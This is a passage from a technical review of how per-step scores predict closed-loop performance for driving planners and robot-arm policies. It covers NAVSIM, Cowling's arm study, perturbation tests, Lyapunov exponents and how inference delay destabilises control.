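### NAVSIM's rule-based score

NAVSIM, a benchmark from 2024, replaces distance from the human's path with a set of rules. The planner receives real sensor data up to one moment and plans a path for the next four seconds. A simple simulator moves the car along this path while the other road users repeat their recorded movements. The planner gets no new observations, so this is still a per-step score. *NAVSIM* (2024) defines it for one scene as

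score = NC × DAC × (5·TTC + 5·EP + 2·C) / 12

- NC (no collision) is 0 if the car causes a collision with a road user, 0.5 if it hits a static object, and 1 otherwise.
- DAC (drivable area compliance) is 0 if the car leaves the road and 1 otherwise.
- TTC (time to collision) is 0 if the car would hit someone within a set time by continuing at its current speed and heading, and 1 otherwise.
- EP (ego progress) is the distance covered as a share of what PDM-Closed estimates to be safely possible.
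- C (comfort) depends on limits for acceleration and jerk.

The benchmark averages the scores from about 12,000 scenes and reports the average as a percentage. A safe, comfortable path scores 0.92 if it covers 80% of the possible distance and 0.79 if it covers half. A car that starts at rest and never moves can score 0.58. A path that hits another car scores 0, however closely it resembles the human driver's.

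The benchmark excludes most scenes that a car could handle by holding its speed and direction. On the rest, a network given only the car's own motion and the navigation goal scores 65.6, camera-based planners score above 83, and the human drivers score 94.8.

*NAVSIM* compares its rule-based score with closed-loop results for 151 planners in the nuPlan simulator. For each of five planner types, the rule-based score tracked closed-loop results better than nuPlan's distance-based score did. Some of this agreement comes from the formula itself, which is a faster version of nuPlan's closed-loop score. The agreement was stronger when the closed-loop runs lasted four seconds instead of 15, as one would expect if errors compound after the four-second plan ends. *NAVSIM* warns that a high score on its metric does not always mean a high closed-loop score.

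Wang and colleagues provide a more independent check because Bench2Drive uses a different simulator and scoring formula. They found eight planners with published results on both benchmarks.

| Planner | NAVSIM score | NAVSIM progress (EP) | Bench2Drive Driving Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 83.4 | 78.8 | 45.8 |
| Hydra-MDP | 86.5 | 78.7 | 60.0 |
| WoTE | 88.3 | 81.9 | 61.7 |
| Hydra-NeXt | 88.6 | 81.8 | 73.9 |
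| VADv2 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 76.2 |
| SafeDrive | 91.6 | 84.3 | 66.8 |
| SparseDriveV2 | 92.0 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| DriveSuprim | 93.5 | 91.3 | 83.0 |

Here ρ is 0.90, and only three of the 28 pairs of planners change order between the two benchmarks. Two of those pairs involve SafeDrive, which ranks third on NAVSIM and fifth on Bench2Drive. SafeDrive has the best collision, road-keeping and time-to-collision sub-scores of the eight planners, and Wang and colleagues argue that its excessive caution causes it to incur penalties for slow driving and run out of time.

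Their own data fit this explanation poorly. Bench2Drive results are reported under two protocols. The older CARLA protocol multiplies the score by 0.7 for each slow-driving infraction, while the newer one reports speed separately and relaxes the time limit. Hydra-NeXt scores 65.9 under the older protocol and 73.9 under the newer one. The table above uses the newer protocol, so slow-driving penalties should not affect it. SafeDrive also makes more progress on NAVSIM than Hydra-NeXt and VADv2, the two planners that overtake it on Bench2Drive. SafeDrive might still lose points by waiting too long for a gap in traffic and never finishing a route, but published averages cannot show whether this happened.

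Progress is the best single predictor of the Driving Score, with ρ = 0.83. The collision sub-score has a correlation of only 0.45, but all eight planners score between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so it barely distinguishes them. Wang and colleagues also tried a simpler formula, NC × DAC × EP, which gave the same correlation of 0.90, as did several other formulas, including the sum DAC + EP. Eight planners are too few to show which formula is best.

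The planners are also too few to estimate the correlation precisely. By the usual approximation, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.55 to 0.98. Among the five planners with the highest NAVSIM scores, ρ drops to 0.6, so the score may separate weak planners from strong ones better than it ranks the strong ones. Most of the Driving Scores come from a single benchmark run, and repeating a run with another random seed can change the result by about five points. The planners differ in their networks, sensors and training data, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that even the versions of one planner tested on the two benchmarks may not match exactly.

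A comparison from November 2026 points the other way. Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Lao Siji*, ran planners on three closed-loop benchmarks that reconstruct real streets from recordings and render what the car would see as it moves. On AlpaSim, a run scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays at least four metres from its route corridor. Otherwise the score depends on progress. Six of the planners have NAVSIM scores:

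| Planner | NAVSIM score | AlpaSim score (0 to 1) | AlpaSim scenes scored zero, of 433 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.35 | 217 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.33 | 245 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.19 | 299 |
| py123d_garage | 88.6 | 0.77 | 63 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.91 | 35 |
| openpilot | 82.0 | 0.38 | 247 |

Across six planners, the rank correlation between NAVSIM and AlpaSim scores is −0.6. DrivoR scored within about a point of the human drivers on NAVSIM but got zero in half of the AlpaSim scenes. On the other two benchmarks, HUGSIM and Odyssey, the correlations for the same planners are about 0.3 and 0.1.

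This result needs as much caution as the 0.90. Lao Siji and py123d_garage had trained in closed loop on scenes from the same collection that AlpaSim uses for testing, and Lao Siji's developers used the 433 test scenes to choose their final version. Without these two, only four planners remain, and the correlation is −0.2. These four also had to work with images resampled from unfamiliar cameras.

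Lao Siji is a version of openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, adapted with closed-loop training. The adaptation raised the NAVSIM score by 6.5 points and the AlpaSim score from 0.38 to 0.91. Much of the extra training taught the system to get back on course after drifting, which a single four-second plan hardly tests. NAVSIM scores may therefore predict closed-loop performance reasonably well among planners trained in similar ways, but poorly when some of them have been trained to recover from their own mistakes.

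### One model family at different sizes

The driving company Waymo has published the strongest evidence for per-step scores. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained models of a single design on 447,000 hours of driving to predict the movements of up to eight road users. The models had between 900,000 and 118 million parameters and used seven different amounts of computing power. As computing power increased, training loss and displacement error fell smoothly.

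The researchers then briefly trained the models to drive along a given route and tested them in 30-second simulations. Ten times a second, the model generated 128 possible futures, the system selected one as its plan, and the car followed it until the next plan replaced it. The number of failed runs also fell as computing power increased, along a similar curve that flattened towards a constant. Baniodeh and colleagues conclude that open-loop performance can be a good proxy for closed-loop performance.

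The definition of failure makes the per-step scores and closed-loop results more likely to agree. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much further or much less far than the human driver had. A car that drove safely but more slowly than the human could therefore fail, so the closed-loop measure partly rewards imitation, as the per-step scores do. The researchers also used closed-loop runs to adjust each model's preference for progress until all the models were about equally assertive. This makes the comparison of model sizes fair, but it removes a difference that might have changed the ranking. They caution that the range of computing power was too small to establish a mathematical law.

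The result is still compatible with the poor correlations between different planners. Take imitators A and B again. A reacts too weakly, and B adds a constant offset. Suppose that more training halves either one's mistake:

| | Per-step error on the expert's run | Outcome under the imitator's own control |
|---|---|---|
| Imitator A | 0.025 | breaks the machine at step 162 |
| Imitator A, mistake halved | 0.013 | returns to zero |
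| Imitator B | 0.05 | settles at 0.5 |
| Imitator B, mistake halved | 0.025 | settles at 0.25 |

A lower per-step error means a better run within each family, but not necessarily between families. The original A and the improved B have the same per-step error, yet only A breaks the machine. Larger models of one design may mostly make the same kinds of mistakes in smaller amounts. Models with different designs, inputs and training objectives can make different kinds of mistakes, and an average error does not show which kinds the feedback will amplify.

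Wang and colleagues cite the Waymo study by Baniodeh and colleagues as evidence that the relationship between per-step scores and closed-loop performance does not hold across architectures, but that study tested only one architecture. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that differences in design may explain other groups' results, but they did not test this.

### Four policies on one robot arm

In manipulation, a single study covers both kinds of comparison. Cowling, whose ball-and-basket task appeared earlier, trained four policies on 12, 25, 50, 100 or 200 demonstrations. The policies were ACT, which predicts 100 steps of joint commands at once; Diffusion Policy; and two vision-language-action models pretrained on other data, SmolVLA and π0.5. Cowling trained Diffusion Policy both with and without the idle moments at the start of each demonstration. Cowling scored 82 checkpoints (saved versions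 of the networks) on 25 demonstrations kept out of training, then ran 930 rollouts of up to 30 seconds each on the real arm, with the ball in one of ten standard positions.

Within each policy, lower error went with more success. More demonstrations improve both, however, so the correlation might reflect nothing except the amount of data. To test this, Cowling simulated rollouts in which a checkpoint's chance of success depended only on its number of demonstrations. The simulated correlations were about as strong as the real ones:

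| Policy | ρ between error and success | ρ expected from the amount of data alone | ρ among checkpoints with the same data |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | −0.88 | −0.89 | +0.28 |
| SmolVLA | −0.68 | −0.62 | −0.08 |
| π0.5 | −0.55 | −0.50 | −0.22 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle moments removed | −0.48 | −0.48 | +0.11 |
| Diffusion Policy, idle moments kept | −0.23 | −0.34 | −0.16 |

The last column compares checkpoints trained on the same demonstrations, and none of its values is distinguishable from zero. Cowling could have learned as much by counting the demonstrations as by measuring the error. Ten rollouts leave an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points in a success rate, so this test could easily miss small differences. Some of the differences were large, though. Four SmolVLA networks trained on the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their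 ten rollouts. SmolVLA networks that differed only in their seeds had errors within about 1% of each other.

Across policies with 200 demonstrations, those with lower error tended to succeed less often (ρ = +0.90 between error and success). Diffusion Policy with the idle moments kept had the lowest error in the study but succeeded in only 3 of 110 rollouts.

Part of the inversion comes from how Cowling calculated the error, which covers all the steps a policy executes before its next observation. That is 24 steps for Diffusion Policy and 100 for ACT. Predictions get worse further into the future, so this calculation favors Diffusion Policy. The ranking also has only five entries, and chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong, in either direction, about 8% of the time.

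SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fairer comparison because both execute 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, SmolVLA had a slightly lower error than π0.5 (4.98 versus 5.11 in the arm's joint units), but it succeeded in only 38% of rollouts, compared with 73% for π0.5. Nearly all of this gap came from the 19 of 40 rollouts in which SmolVLA never moved the arm, whereas π0.5 always moved it. When the arm did move, SmolVLA succeeded 71% of the time and π0.5 73%, about as similar as their errors would suggest.

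### The arm that never starts

The demonstrations never show an arm that fails to start. The closest they come is the idle frames before the person begins to move. The recorded command in those frames is to hold still, so a policy that never starts the arm moving matches it exactly. Later frames show the arm already moving, regardless of the policy's failure to start it, so the policy only has to continue a movement that the person began.

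In a rollout, the same policy holds still, receives almost the same image, and holds still again. A small bias towards waiting can therefore stop the whole run. Cowling compares this to driving policies that failed to pull away after learning from data in which stopped cars usually stay stopped.

Removing the idle moments from the training data raised success in matched versions of Diffusion Policy from 2 of 40 rollouts to 34 of 70. Errors on held-out demonstrations got slightly worse, though the error figures before and after are not strictly comparable because the held-out demonstrations had been trimmed too.

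Lighting also affected performance. The test room was dimmer than it had been during the demonstrations. The Diffusion Policy checkpoints trained with the idle moments kept moved the arm in 16 of 50 rollouts in brighter light, but in only 2 of 50 in dim light. Held-out demonstrations recorded in the original lighting could not have revealed this sensitivity either.

Once the arm has left its rest pose, it is in the kind of situation the demonstrations cover, and accurate imitation becomes useful. For SmolVLA, error had a correlation of only −0.18 with how often the arm started, but −0.81 with success in the rollouts that did start. The second correlation covers checkpoints trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations, so the amount of data may explain much of it, as it did for the overall correlations. The task also has a horizon of only 30 seconds and one object to move, so a policy has little time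 to drift from the demonstrated states. The relationship could well be weaker over an hour of continuous work.

### What a per-step score is good for

Per-step scores are quick to compute and repeatable. Cowling scored one ACT checkpoint in about three minutes, and nobody had to reset the ball. NAVSIM gives a deterministic planner the same score every time, whereas a closed-loop result can shift with the random seed. This makes per-step scores useful during development, when a team compares many versions of the same system.

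Cowling recommends per-step scores for deciding when to stop training and for catching broken runs, such as those with a faulty training recipe. Which score is used matters even for these purposes. Diffusion Policy and SmolVLA learn by repairing demonstrations that the training program has deliberately corrupted, and their loss measures how well they repair them. On held-out demonstrations, this loss rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error of the commands they produced stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended every one of these runs at a tenth of its planned length.

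Sub-scores can help with diagnosis. If a NAVSIM planner often leaves the road in its four-second plans, its developers can investigate the problem before any closed-loop test. A high score is weaker evidence, as DrivoR's results on AlpaSim show. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* recommends that claims about a driving system rest on at least one score from real recordings and one closed-loop test with reactive traffic. For robot arms, Cowling advises against using held-out error to choose between policy families, random seeds or fully trained checkpoints, or even to decide which ones to test on the robot. In this study, a team that tested only the policy with the lowest error would have picked the one that hardly ever moved.

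Developers can design better per-step tests when they know which failure they are looking for. To catch policies that fail to start moving the arm, Cowling proposes showing a policy the opening frames of held-out demonstrations, with the arm still at rest, and checking whether its predicted commands would move the arm within the first second. Cowling has not yet tried this, but if the results match how often the real arm starts, developers could screen for the failure without running the robot.

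## How can error growth be measured?

Imitator A broke the machine because its errors grew as the machine drifted. An engineer can measure this growth directly by introducing a small error on purpose and watching how it changes over time.

### The perturbation test

The test needs a simulator that can return to a saved state. For the bin task, it works as follows:

1. Save the state at some point in a run, for example when the gripper is 5 cm above the battery.
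2. Let the policy continue for a fixed number of steps, called the window, and record the run.
3. Go back to the saved state and let the policy continue again, but add a small error to its first action.
4. Calculate the gap between the two runs at every step, for example the distance between the two gripper positions.
5. Plot the logarithm of the gap against the step number and fit a straight line. Its slope is the propagation rate, λ.

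A gap that changes by the same percentage at every step appears as a straight line on this plot. Every ln 2/|λ| steps, the gap doubles if λ is positive and halves if λ is negative.

Many policies, including diffusion policies, act partly at random, so two runs from the same state would separate even without a perturbation. To prevent this, the tester gives both runs the same sequence of random numbers. The tester also perturbs each state in several directions, because an error to the left may grow while an upward error dies out.

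Suppose a gap of 1 mm grows by 25% a step for four steps and then stops growing:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap (mm) | 1.00 | 1.25 | 1.56 | 1.95 | 2.44 | 2.44 |
| Logarithm of the gap | 0 | 0.22 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.89 |

The best-fit line through these nine points has a slope of 0.11, which gives a doubling time of about 6 steps. If the tester keeps recording until step 24 and the gap stays at 2.44 mm, the slope drops to 0.019 and the doubling time rises to 37 steps. The robot did the same thing in both cases, so a propagation rate means little unless it is reported with the measurement window.

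### Twelve simulated manipulation tasks

Goyal (2026), in *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, ran this test on twelve simulated tasks, ranging from lifting an object to hanging up a tool and turning on a kitchen tap. Six tasks had their own diffusion policies, and the four kitchen tasks used GR00T N1.5, a general-purpose robot policy from NVIDIA. The other two had no policy, so Goyal tested them only on recorded demonstrations.

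The perturbation was a random error in the movement part of one action. Goyal set its size to the policy's average error on held-out demonstrations, so the test shows what happens after a typical mistake by the policy.

Goyal measured how this error grew in two ways. Under open-loop execution, the simulator replayed the remaining actions unchanged, so only the physics of the arm and its surroundings could increase or reduce the error. Under closed-loop execution, the policy replanned at every step in both runs and could react to the error.

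Each state received eight perturbations, and its label depended on two conditions on their average growth rate, λ. First, |λ| had to be large enough to double or halve the gap over the window, which for K steps means at least ln 2/K (0.029 for 24 steps and 0.087 for 8). Second, |λ| had to be at least 2.365 times its standard error, the usual 95% test for eight measurements. A state that met both conditions counted as unstable if λ was positive and stable if it was negative. All other states counted as unresolved.

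Most of these states were "unresolved" mainly because their rates were small, rather than because of noisy measurement. In the demonstrations of the lifting task, only 543 of 2,485 states passed the first gate, and 97% of those passed the second. For most states, then, the fitted line showed the gap changing by less than a factor of two over 24 steps. Some of them may be stable in the long run, since a gap that shrinks by 2% a step fails the first gate but would almost vanish within 300 steps.

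Under open-loop execution with a 24-step window, at most 5.5% of the states in any task were confidently stable, while between 3% and 31% were unstable. The results were similar whether the states came from demonstrations or from the policy's own rollouts. For tool hanging, the median rate was 0.026 in demonstrations and 0.021 in rollouts. Leaving the demonstrated states therefore did not seem to make the physics amplify errors much more.

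Stable states were also uncommon when the policy could replan. Goyal found between 3 and 88 per task in closed loop, compared with hundreds that were not stable. Of the states where an error grew under open-loop execution, most became unresolved in closed loop, some remained unstable, and almost none became stable.

The shift from unstable to unresolved may partly reflect a difference in window length. The diffusion policies predicted only 8 actions at a time, so Goyal measured their planned chunks over 8 steps but their closed-loop runs over 24. As in the 1 mm example, a longer window alone can move a state out of the unstable class. The comparison is fairer for the kitchen tasks, where both windows could be 24 steps long, and there too replanning almost never turned growth into contraction.

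Goyal suggests that the policies recover poorly because they learned from expert demonstrations with few examples of recovery, and recommends training on deliberately disturbed runs. Zhang and colleagues' noise experiments support this advice, but Goyal did not compare policies trained with and without disturbances. The closed-loop test also made the diffusion policies replan after every action. A robot that executes eight actions between observations behaves differently from both versions of the test.

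### Early growth and the choice of window

Goyal refitted the open-loop rates over the first 8 steps of the same recorded gaps. The share of unstable states rose sharply, as these results for demonstration states show:

| Task | Unstable, 24 steps | Unstable, 8 steps | Stable, 24 steps | Stable, 8 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 21.1% | 69.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Can | 15.1% | 60.6% | 2.9% | 1.4% |
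| Tool hanging | 31.3% | 65.6% | 1.4% | 1.2% |
| Coffee | 18.4% | 42.0% | 5.5% | 5.2% |
| Open cabinet | 3.2% | 74.4% | 1.2% | 2.3% |

The gaps typically grew fast for the first few steps and then flattened. An 8-step window mostly captures the growth, while a 24-step window averages it with the flat part. The window length mattered more than the threshold. On the lifting task, raising the threshold from a twofold to a threefold change lowered the 24-step share from 21.1% to 15.9%, and reducing it to a 1.5-fold change raised the share to 29.8%.

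Goyal attributes the flattening to the geometry of the tasks, which limits how far two runs can separate. The form of the commands could also contribute. If a command means "move 2 mm to the left" rather than "go to this position", one wrong command shifts the arm for the rest of the chunk, because the policy can't correct the error until it takes another observation.

Both windows are useful because the 8-step figure measures an error's effect within one short chunk, while the 24-step figure shows whether the growth continues. Goyal points out that a short chunk may end while the gap is still growing, whereas a longer one includes the period after it levels off, so shortening chunks could conceivably make matters worse. The experiment does not settle this because it introduced only one error per run.

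The theorem that long enough chunks prevent errors from compounding assumes a single decay factor for the whole system. Incremental stability allows a gap to widen before it shrinks, so early growth alone does not contradict that assumption. But the gap should then shrink, and in these results it usually did not do so over 24 steps. The rates also varied widely between states of the same task, so a chunk length calculated from one decay factor would be doubtful.

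### Predicting the rate from camera images

A real robot cannot save its state and try an action twice, so Goyal tested whether a network could predict the open-loop result from recent camera frames and the robot's readings of its own position. V-JEPA 2, a video network pretrained on other data, processed the frames, and a small additional network made the prediction.

The predictor was fairly good at separating unstable states from stable ones. On states from demonstrations and rollouts, its AUROC (the probability that it ranks a random unstable state above a random stable one) ranged from 0.63 to 0.94, compared with 0.5 for guessing. But this test left out the unresolved states, which were the majority. Some tasks had only a handful of stable states, so their scores are unreliable.

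Predicting the rate itself was harder. The predictor's average error was 22% lower than always guessing the median rate would give on the lifting demonstrations, but no lower on the can task. At the states where GR00T replanned in the kitchen tasks, the camera-based predictor did worse than guessing the median on three of four tasks. Adding the planned actions as input usually helped, as one would expect, because the open-loop rate depends on the actions the robot is about to execute.

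Closed-loop rates also depend on how the policy will react, and the results varied more between tasks. The correlation between the predicted and measured rankings was 0.82 for lifting but only 0.24 for tool hanging. Images therefore contain some information about where errors will grow, but probably not enough to choose a chunk length for each state of a precise task.

### Lyapunov exponents and repeated rescaling

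Mathematicians avoid the choice of window by letting the run become infinitely long and the starting gap infinitely small. The resulting rate is the maximal Lyapunov exponent:

λ₁ = lim (1/t) · ln(gap after t steps / starting gap)

Under imitator A, the machine's next state is 1.01x, so the exponent is ln 1.01, or about 0.01, and a gap between two runs doubles about every 70 steps. Under imitator B, the exponent is ln 0.9, or about −0.105. B's constant offset doesn't affect the exponent because it shifts both runs by the same amount.

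A gap between two physical systems cannot grow exponentially forever. For example, the legs of two simulated walkers can only get so far out of step. Once they reach that limit, the average growth rate falls towards zero as the simulation continues. In the late 1970s, Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues developed a method that avoids this problem by repeatedly rescaling the gap to keep it small. *The Lyapunov Characteristic Exponents and their computation* (Skokos, 2008) describes the method in detail.

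In the simplest version of the method, the tester starts a second run 0.0001 units from the first and lets both continue for ten steps. The tester records the logarithm of the factor by which the gap has grown, then moves the second run back along the line between them until the gap is 0.0001 again. Both runs then continue for another ten steps, and the process repeats. After many rounds, the sum of the logarithms divided by the total number of steps is the estimated exponent.

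For example, if the gap changes by factors of 3, 2, 0.5 and 4 in four rounds totalling 40 steps, the estimated exponent is ln(3 × 2 × 0.5 × 4)/40 = 0.062 per step, a doubling time of about 11 steps. The direction of the first perturbation hardly matters, because the fastest-growing part soon dominates. A system has as many exponents as state variables. To find more than the largest, the tester follows several perturbations at once and makes them perpendicular again at each rescaling. Otherwise they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth.

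According to Skokos, researchers largely replaced the second run with equations for an infinitesimal gap, which proved more reliable. Some robot simulators can now supply these equations automatically. *Enhancing Robotic System Robustness via Lyapunov Exponent-Based Optimization* (Fadini and Coros, 2024) uses such a simulator to study an arm, a falling spider-like robot and a crawling quadruped. It measures robustness by the sum of all the Lyapunov exponents, which shows whether a small cloud of nearby states shrinks in volume. The sum can miss error growth in a single direction, because the cloud can stretch in that direction while its volume shrinks.

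A robot's steady gait normally has an exponent of zero, because a push can leave the robot slightly ahead in its stride, and this lead neither grows nor shrinks. Fadini and Coros demonstrate this effect on a simple oscillator. Estimates of the exponent converge slowly. If a gap grows in proportion to time, the true exponent is zero, but the estimate after t steps is roughly (ln t)/t, which is still 0.007 after 1,000 steps.

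### Exponents of reinforcement-learning policies

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, applied Benettin's method to policies that had learned by trial and error. They trained the policies with three algorithms, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. They took measurements from 20 starting states, each over 1,000 steps, with a starting gap of 0.0001 and rescaling the gap every ten steps.

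For comparison, they also measured a passive controller that takes no actions. Its exponent was zero on every task, so small gaps neither grew nor shrank exponentially. SAC and TD3 had negative exponents on three simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. On the four tasks with a two-legged walker or a running cheetah, all three algorithms had positive exponents. The feedback from the policies therefore made the systems sensitive to small changes.

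Dreamer V3's exponent for walking was 0.16, so a gap doubled about every four steps and could grow from 0.0001 to 1 in fewer than 60. The policy still earned 949 of a possible 1,000 points. But Young and Pugeault showed that the sensitivity could be harmful. When they changed the torso angle of a walker controlled by SAC by 0.0005 degrees, the runs separated after about 50 steps and earned noticeably different rewards.

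The passive controller is a limited comparison, since a walker that takes no actions cannot walk. It leaves open whether walking well requires this much sensitivity. A later study suggests that it does not. Young and Pugeault (2026), in *GIFT*, took trained policies, picked the best of 128 runs for each, and trained the policy further to follow that run. They tested SAC and another algorithm, PPO, on walkers and humanoids. The humanoid walking task gave these averages:

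| Policy | Reward (maximum 1,000) | Lyapunov exponent |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 920 | 0.192 |
| SAC with further training | 940 | 0.003 |
| PPO | 28 | 0.012 |
| PPO with further training | 4 | 0.005 |

Further training cut SAC's exponents by a factor of 8 to 56 across the six tasks, and reward changed little on most of them. Young and Pugeault also report a roughly tenfold reduction for PPO, but their figures show a reduction of about threefold at most, and a slight increase on one task. The remaining exponents are all positive, but many are so close to zero that one could hardly tell the difference from a 1,000-step run.

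The PPO humanoid, like Cowling's motionless arm, failed at its task without being sensitive to small changes. Its exponent was a sixteenth of SAC's, probably because it had fallen over, and a humanoid on the floor reacts little to a small push. The SAC humanoid was highly sensitive but usually walked well. Sensitivity can still cause failures. In one run, the SAC humanoid fell, while the version with further training stayed upright from the same starting position.

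Young and Pugeault attribute much of the sensitivity to the reward. The walking reward depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so it does not directly constrain how the policy moves the arms and legs. Some of the measured growth may therefore be in movements that do not matter for the task. A tester can reduce this problem by measuring the gap in quantities that do matter, such as the distance between gripper and battery.

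### Contact and imperfect resets

Contact complicates all these measurements because the dynamics change abruptly. Suppose two copies of a robot's foot fall at 1 m/s, one of them 1 mm higher than the other. The lower foot lands and stops, and the higher one lands a millisecond later, which closes the height gap. The impact changes only the speed of each foot, so the gap closes because the feet land at different times. Kong, Payne and colleagues (2023) explain in *Saltation Matrices* that equations for small gaps must account for this difference in timing as well as for the impact. Equations that include only the impact wrongly predict that the 1 mm gap remains.

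Comparing two simulated runs automatically accounts for differences in contact timing, since each run makes contact at its own moment. But the result can depend on the size of the perturbation. A change of a thousandth of a millimetre may leave both grippers closing on the battery, while one of 2 mm makes one gripper miss. A Lyapunov exponent describes only the first case, so perturbations as large as the policy's real errors, like Goyal's, are more informative for manipulation.

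The simulator must also return to exactly the same state, which is difficult. The physics engine MuJoCo stores the accelerations from the previous step as a first guess for the next calculation. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation* documentation, restarting with a different guess has a negligible effect on the physics, but many systems amplify the difference exponentially. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested another engine, PhysX, in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* and found that runs restored after objects had touched drifted apart by millimetres to centimetres. They had to replay each run from the beginning.

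They also found cases where PhysX detected a collision that had not happened and flung the object away. In one case, a can's speed jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s in a single physics step. If this happened in only one of the two runs, a perturbation test would record enormous error growth unrelated to the policy.

Simulators that run on graphics processors have another source of error. As *PhysLDM* (2026) explains, these processors can add the same numbers in a different order on each run, which changes the rounding. *GPUSimBench* (2026) found that these rounding differences accumulate in long runs with many contacts, even with fixed random seeds. Evaluators can check for this by repeating the unperturbed run several times. If the repetitions separate about as fast as the perturbed run does, the test has measured the simulator's noise.

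On hardware, where nobody can restore a state exactly, researchers can estimate exponents from long recordings. *Control of Powered Ankle-Foot Prostheses on Compliant Terrain* (2025) does this for people walking, with 150 strides per recording. The method finds moments when the body was in nearly the same state and measures how quickly the movements that follow separate. It suits repetitive motion such as walking better than a task the robot performs once.

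Sensor noise can distort these estimates. In *A Stable Measure of Chaos in Dynamical Systems using Persistent Homology* (2026), adding 2.5% noise to runs of a simulated chaotic system substantially lowered the estimated exponent, probably because noise makes even the closest pairs of states look some distance apart, so the gap appears to have less room to grow. A robot with noisy sensors could look more stable than it is.

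### Repeated errors and dangerous moments

A perturbation test introduces one error, but a policy makes a new one at almost every step. If each error persists without growing, a robot that errs by 1 mm per step in the same direction is 100 mm off after 100 steps. If the directions are random, it is typically about 10 mm off. Errors in many of Goyal's unresolved states could therefore add up to a problem over a long run, even though a single error there does little harm.

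Averages can also hide the moments when a robot is most likely to fail. Suppose a gap halves in each of the first nine parts of a run and grows a hundredfold in the tenth. Over the whole run it shrinks to about a fifth of its original size, so the average growth rate is negative. But a 1 mm error just before the tenth part still grows to 10 cm, enough for the robot to miss the battery completely.

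Goyal's data contain this kind of variation. In the lifting demonstrations, the gap would double in 46 steps at the median rate, but at one state in twenty it doubled in fewer than four. A policy can also be more sensitive at some moments than at others. *Let It Be Simple* (2026) measured how strongly a vision-language-action model's planned actions depended on the random numbers it started from. In four demonstrations, this dependence peaked when the gripper opened or closed, when a mistake can make the robot drop the object.

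Both studies by Young and Pugeault report the interquartile mean of the exponent over the starting states, which discards the highest and lowest quarters of the results. This makes the average less sensitive to outliers, but it also removes the starting states from which errors grow fastest. A safety assessment should report those states separately. Even then, a test covers only the states tested, whereas a stability proof can cover every state in a region.

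## How do delay, perception and planning layers cause instability?

Different teams often build and test a robot's cameras, policy, planner and motor control separately. The robot can still be unstable when every part passes its tests. For example, a policy that chooses the right action for every image can make an arm swing further and further off target if the images arrive late.

### Late corrections

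Take again the gripper that corrects a fraction k of its sideways gap at every step. With k = 0.5 and up-to-date images, a gap of 10 mm halves each time. Now suppose each correction relies on an image from d steps earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−d)

With d = 3, the gripper moves 5 mm in each of the first four steps because the images still show the original gap. It reaches the battery after two steps and overshoots by 10 mm after four. The swings then grow, with peaks of 12.5 mm, 15 mm and 17.8 mm. With d = 2, the peaks are 7.5 mm, 5.6 mm and 4.1 mm, and the gap shrinks toward zero.

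The gap shrinks to zero exactly when the gain k is between 0 and 2cos(dπ/(2d+1)), where d is the delay in time steps. *The asymptotic stability of x(n+1) − x(n) + Ax(n−k) = 0* (Matsunaga, 1999) gives this condition and credits it to Levin and May (1976) and Kuruklis (1994).

| Delay d, in steps | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper limit on k | 2 | 1 | 0.618 | 0.445 | 0.116 |

At the limit, the gap oscillates with constant amplitude. Substituting an oscillation that advances by an angle ω per step into the equation gives k = 2·sin(ω/2) and ω = π/(2d+1), which together give the formula. A full oscillation takes 4d + 2 steps, or 14 steps when d = 3.

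The gripper overshoots because it repeats corrections that the images do not show yet. A policy can avoid this by storing its recent commands. It calculates the current gap by adding the commands it has sent since the image was taken to the gap in the image, and the limit on k returns to 2. This works only if the arm has carried out the commands exactly and nothing else has moved the battery.

A per-step score cannot show instability caused by delay, because the tester waits as long as the policy takes to answer. A simulator that pauses while the policy computes also removes the effect of this delay.

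### Inference delay in current policies

*Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) measures delay as the number of control steps between an observation and the action chunk computed from it. For example, π0, a vision-language-action model with 3 billion parameters, sends 50 commands a second, so each step lasts 20 ms. The first stage of its computation alone takes 46 ms on an RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. Even a speed-optimised version of OpenVLA, a larger model, needed at least 321 ms on a data-centre processor.

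Newer models are not always faster. *Xiaomi-Robotics-0* (2026) reports 80 ms on an RTX 4090. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (Agouzoul, 2026) reports 405 ms for SmolVLA on an older card. At 50 commands a second, that delay would last about 20 steps.

Running the model on a remote computer adds network delay. Using estimates from *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (2026), Agouzoul puts π0's delay at two steps on a robot's own computer and 13 steps on a slow cloud server reached over 4G. The estimates come from a model of the hardware and are probably optimistic, since they give 31 ms for the whole computation on an RTX 4090, while Black and colleagues report 46 ms for the first stage alone.

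A faster graphics processor does not always reduce delay. *Where Is VLA Inference Time Spent?* (2026) finds that the bottleneck can be the processor's computing power, its memory bandwidth or the CPU that sends it work, depending on the stage of inference. *VLA-HWBench* (2026) is therefore useful because it times the complete path from observation to action, for 18 models on two on-board computers.

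The formula above does not give a safe delay for these policies, since none of them multiplies a gap by a fixed k. They also execute actions in chunks, which changes the effect of a delay.

### Computing one chunk while executing another

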